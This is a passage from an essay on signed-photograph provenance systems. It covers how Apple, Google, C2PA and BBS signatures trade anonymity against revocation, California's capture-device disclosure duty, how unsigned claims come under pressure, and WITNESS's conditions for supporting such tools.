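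Paquin has built prototypes of both solutions. The BBS prototype uses a toy credential, and C2PA would have to change its standard to accept BBS signatures. The other prototype works with the certificates that cameras have now, so it is more promising in the short term. But current checking software cannot read the result, so an insurer would see an error.

Any such system hides a person only in a crowd. If a photographer reveals her agency, and the agency has three people in the city, the proof leaves three suspects. Ryan's Birthmark proposal puts each camera in a group of about 1,000, which sounds safer, but a group can also work as a label. With 100 million phones there would be 100,000 groups. If 500 other people photograph a demonstration, the number of them that one would expect in the employee's group is

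500 / 100,000 = 0.005

A group protects a photographer well only if everyone in it could plausibly have taken the picture. If outsiders could see that the employee's receipt and an anonymous picture of the demonstration came from the same group, they could infer that the employee almost certainly took both. Birthmark's public ledger does not list the groups, so only those who handle the registration could make this connection.

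| Arrangement | Can the public or a verifier link two photographs by their signatures? | Can the issuer or maker? |
|---|---|---|
| One key per device | Yes | Yes |
| One certificate per photograph (Pixel) | No | Yes if it kept logs, which Google says it does not |
| A common signature (Apple) | No | Yes, through the revocation record |
| Groups of about 1,000 cameras (Birthmark) | No | Apparently, since the maker approves each registration |
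| BBS signatures | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof over a certificate | No | No |

### Anonymity against revocation

The last two rows look best for a witness, but they cause a problem when someone extracts a camera's key and sells forgeries. To withdraw all the photographs from that camera, somebody has to be able to identify them, and whoever can do that can also link an honest person's pictures to one another.

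Google keeps no record linking photographs to the phone that took them, so it can revoke one photograph at a time but not everything from a phone. Apple does keep this record, which gives it a stronger defence against forgers, but a court could ask for it. A maker could delete the record after a fixed period, though it could then no longer revoke older pictures by sensor. Keeping the record for two years would probably cover nearly all expense claims, while photographs for a war crimes trial might need 20 years.

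Apple does not give people who view the pictures access to the record. Viewing devices check a revocation list stored on the device, without revealing to Apple or anyone else which picture someone is looking at. However, if the only additions to the list one day were 40 photographs, observers might guess that they all came from one sensor. Apple could avoid this by releasing revocations from several sensors together, or by adding them gradually.

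Cryptography offers a partial way out. Each phone could keep a secret number d and attach a tag to every photograph, using a fresh random number r and a function F that nobody can practically reverse:

tag = (r, F(d, r))

Without d, two tags from one phone look unrelated, even to the maker. If investigators find d inside a forger's program, they can publish it. Every verifier can then compute F(d, r) for each photograph it receives and reject any whose tag matches. Trusted Platform Modules have long had a similar anonymous attestation scheme.

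This needs no central record, but it works only if investigators obtain the number d, and a careful forger will not leave it where they can find it. Publishing d also links all the genuine pictures the phone ever took to one another. If a thief extracted d from a stolen phone, the owner's pictures would lose both their proof of authenticity and their anonymity.

Another possibility is to divide the linking record among, say, five organisations, so that opening it requires the cooperation of any three. No single company or court could then trace a picture alone, though the arrangement would offer little protection against a government unless the five were in different countries. The procedure would also be slower, but a delay of a few days hardly matters for forged receipts, so this seems a better compromise than a record held by one company.

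The power to revoke is also dangerous. Another of Schneier's readers asks what would stop someone from compromising a journalist's phone so that Apple would invalidate all her photographic evidence. Apple handles single photographs separately, which helps because one proven forgery need not invalidate the rest. It would help more if Apple published its reasons for revoking a sensor and let owners appeal.

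### Opt-in, default and legal duty

The anonymity of signatures matters less to someone who never signs photographs, so it also matters who decides whether a photograph is signed. C2PA describes its goal as "global, opt-in, adoption" of provenance technology by individuals, organisations and devices, but this wording does not specify who makes the choice. For example, a Pixel owner gets signed photographs because Google opted in.

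Apple's Reference Image is off unless the owner turns it on in the settings. Hany Farid, an expert on deepfakes, says in Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* (2026) that wide use will take time because people need new hardware and must choose to use the feature.

Choosing a special signing mode can also reveal that the photographer expected to need proof. If a phone signs every picture by default, the signature on a picture of a police station doesn't make it stand out. Default signing therefore hides a witness among more people, but only if the signatures can't be linked to each other. If each phone used a single key, someone could match an anonymous photograph to family photographs from the same phone and use them to trace the witness.

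California has chosen signing by default, or something close to it. The California Legislature (2025) passed a duty for makers of "capture devices", such as cameras and phones, that applies to devices first produced for sale in the state on or after 1 January 2028. The maker must offer the user the option of a latent disclosure, meaning information in the file that software can read. It has to give

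- the name of the maker;
- the name and version number of the device;
- the time and date when the device created or altered the content.

The device must embed this disclosure by default, but only as far as doing so is technically feasible and compatible with widely adopted specifications. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation. The attorney general and other state bodies can enforce the requirement, but private individuals cannot sue.

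The duty falls on makers, and photographers may turn the disclosure off. The required information contains no name, serial number or location, so a maker can comply without making pictures linkable. The text also doesn't require a signature from secure hardware, so a maker could perhaps comply with a disclosure that a forger can imitate, unless the specifications the industry adopts require more.

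According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier draft would have required the option in third-party camera apps as well as the maker's own. The enacted text does not include third-party apps. TechNet (2025), a coalition of technology companies, still opposed the bill as commercially impractical, particularly for equipment sold to businesses, and expected it to raise costs with little demonstrated benefit. The objection about benefit is partly justified if the disclosure is easy to fake.

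On 30 September 2026 California enacted another law, SB 1000, which took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes it as a major change to the rules on AI-generated content, including an end to the exemption for AI systems with fewer than a million users. The digest in the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) covers a March version of the bill and lists changes for AI providers but none for cameras. The 2028 duty therefore appears unchanged, but camera makers should base their plans on the final text.

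### When the choice stops being free

An off switch is of little use to someone whose insurer distrusts unsigned pictures. The pressure can build without anyone ordering people to sign. Take 1,000 claims, 20 of them fraudulent, and suppose the fraudsters never sign. The insurer treats unsigned claims with more suspicion as the share of fraud among them rises, and the extra questions and delay cost each unsigned claimant

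200 euros × share of fraud among unsigned claims

Honest people differ in how much they dislike signing. Of the 980, 588 would sign to avoid 3 euros' worth of trouble, 294 would need to avoid 9 euros' worth, 78 would need to avoid 30, and 20 would not sign even to avoid 500.

| Who has signed so far | Honest claims still unsigned | Fraud among unsigned claims | Cost of not signing |
|---|---|---|---|
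| Nobody | 980 | 2% | 4 euros |
| Those who wanted 3 euros | 392 | 4.9% | 9.70 euros |
| Those who wanted 9 euros as well | 98 | 17% | 34 euros |
| Those who wanted 30 euros as well | 20 | 50% | 100 euros |

Each time more people sign their photographs, the rest look more suspicious, until each of the remaining 20 seems as likely to be a fraudster as not. Someone hiding from a violent former partner may be among them, with better reasons than most not to reveal where and when they take photographs. The pressure to sign weakens if fraudsters begin to sign too, because a missing signature is then weaker evidence of fraud.

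Signing photographs only at submission addresses much of this objection. The customer takes the picture in the insurer's app, which signs only that file, and the insurer already knows the customer's name. The customer's photographs of friends and protests stay unsigned. For expense claims, this works almost as well as signing every photograph, because the employee can photograph the receipt when filing the claim.

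It works less well for a flooded kitchen that the owner has already dried, or for a witness who has only one chance to take the picture. Apple's negative is a useful compromise in these cases, because the sensor signs at once but the photographer decides later whether to develop or share the result. A Pixel owner can get a similar effect by keeping the signed original and removing the manifest before posting a copy, but has to remember to do this every time. Phone makers could help by leaving the manifest out of ordinary sharing and asking before they include it.

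Employers and insurers also have to limit what they do with the signed files they collect. An accounts department checking that a receipt is genuine has no need to keep the location of the employee's dinner. Deleting the certificate data once a claim is closed would prevent a later search for matching keys, though an insurer may have to keep the data for as long as the claim could go to court.

### What WITNESS supports, and on what conditions

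People who help witnesses to abuse have thought about these trade-offs longer than phone makers have. Gregory writes that WITNESS and the Guardian Project, a group that develops privacy software, began building tools for trustworthy photographs and videos about fifteen years ago, after people dismissed real footage from places such as Syria as fake. Their app is now called ProofMode. They wanted every camera to have a similar mode and discussed the idea with Apple around 2016, but found they were too early.

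Gregory therefore welcomes Reference Image. He calls it the most reliable way yet to capture a photograph that can be shown to depict reality, and credits Apple with not tying trust in a picture to the photographer's identity. He also praises how it can respond when authentication fails, including by revoking every image from a suspect sensor. So the revocation record that a court might demand is part of a feature that a human rights advocate supports, which is reasonable because the mark only helps a witness if people still believe it.

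The support comes with conditions that WITNESS developed well before Apple's launch. Gregory co-wrote a report that assessed such tools against fourteen dilemmas, and he later worked on C2PA's guiding principles and its study of possible harms. WITNESS wants the record to show how a picture was made without requiring the photographer's name, and it wants use of the tool to be optional. The dilemmas in its report include the risk that someone might use these systems for surveillance, the exclusion of people with older or modified phones, and the risk that marks of authenticity might work so well that people stop believing anything without one.

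Reference Image does well on the first two conditions, because it is opt-in and requires neither a name nor a location. It does badly on access, because a witness needs one of the most expensive phones on the market, and people in China cannot use it to document abuses at all. Gregory says Apple has promised to support third-party viewers, which may help people without an Apple device check the pictures.

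Apple cannot meet the last condition alone, because newspapers, courts and insurers decide how to treat unsigned pictures. WITNESS has also taken that argument to regulators, commenting on the European Union's draft code for marking AI-generated content as a member of both working groups (WITNESS, 2026). The European rules it addresses apply to AI systems and those who use them, while California's also cover cameras.

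Gillmor and Stanley (2024), of the American Civil Liberties Union, call content authentication technologies "futile" and object to large technology companies promoting them. Their objection is too strong for expense claims, where a signature stops the two easiest kinds of forgery and the claimant has already given a name. It is harder to answer for a witness, because people may still disbelieve a picture with an excellent signature, and a badly designed signature could lead the police to the witness.
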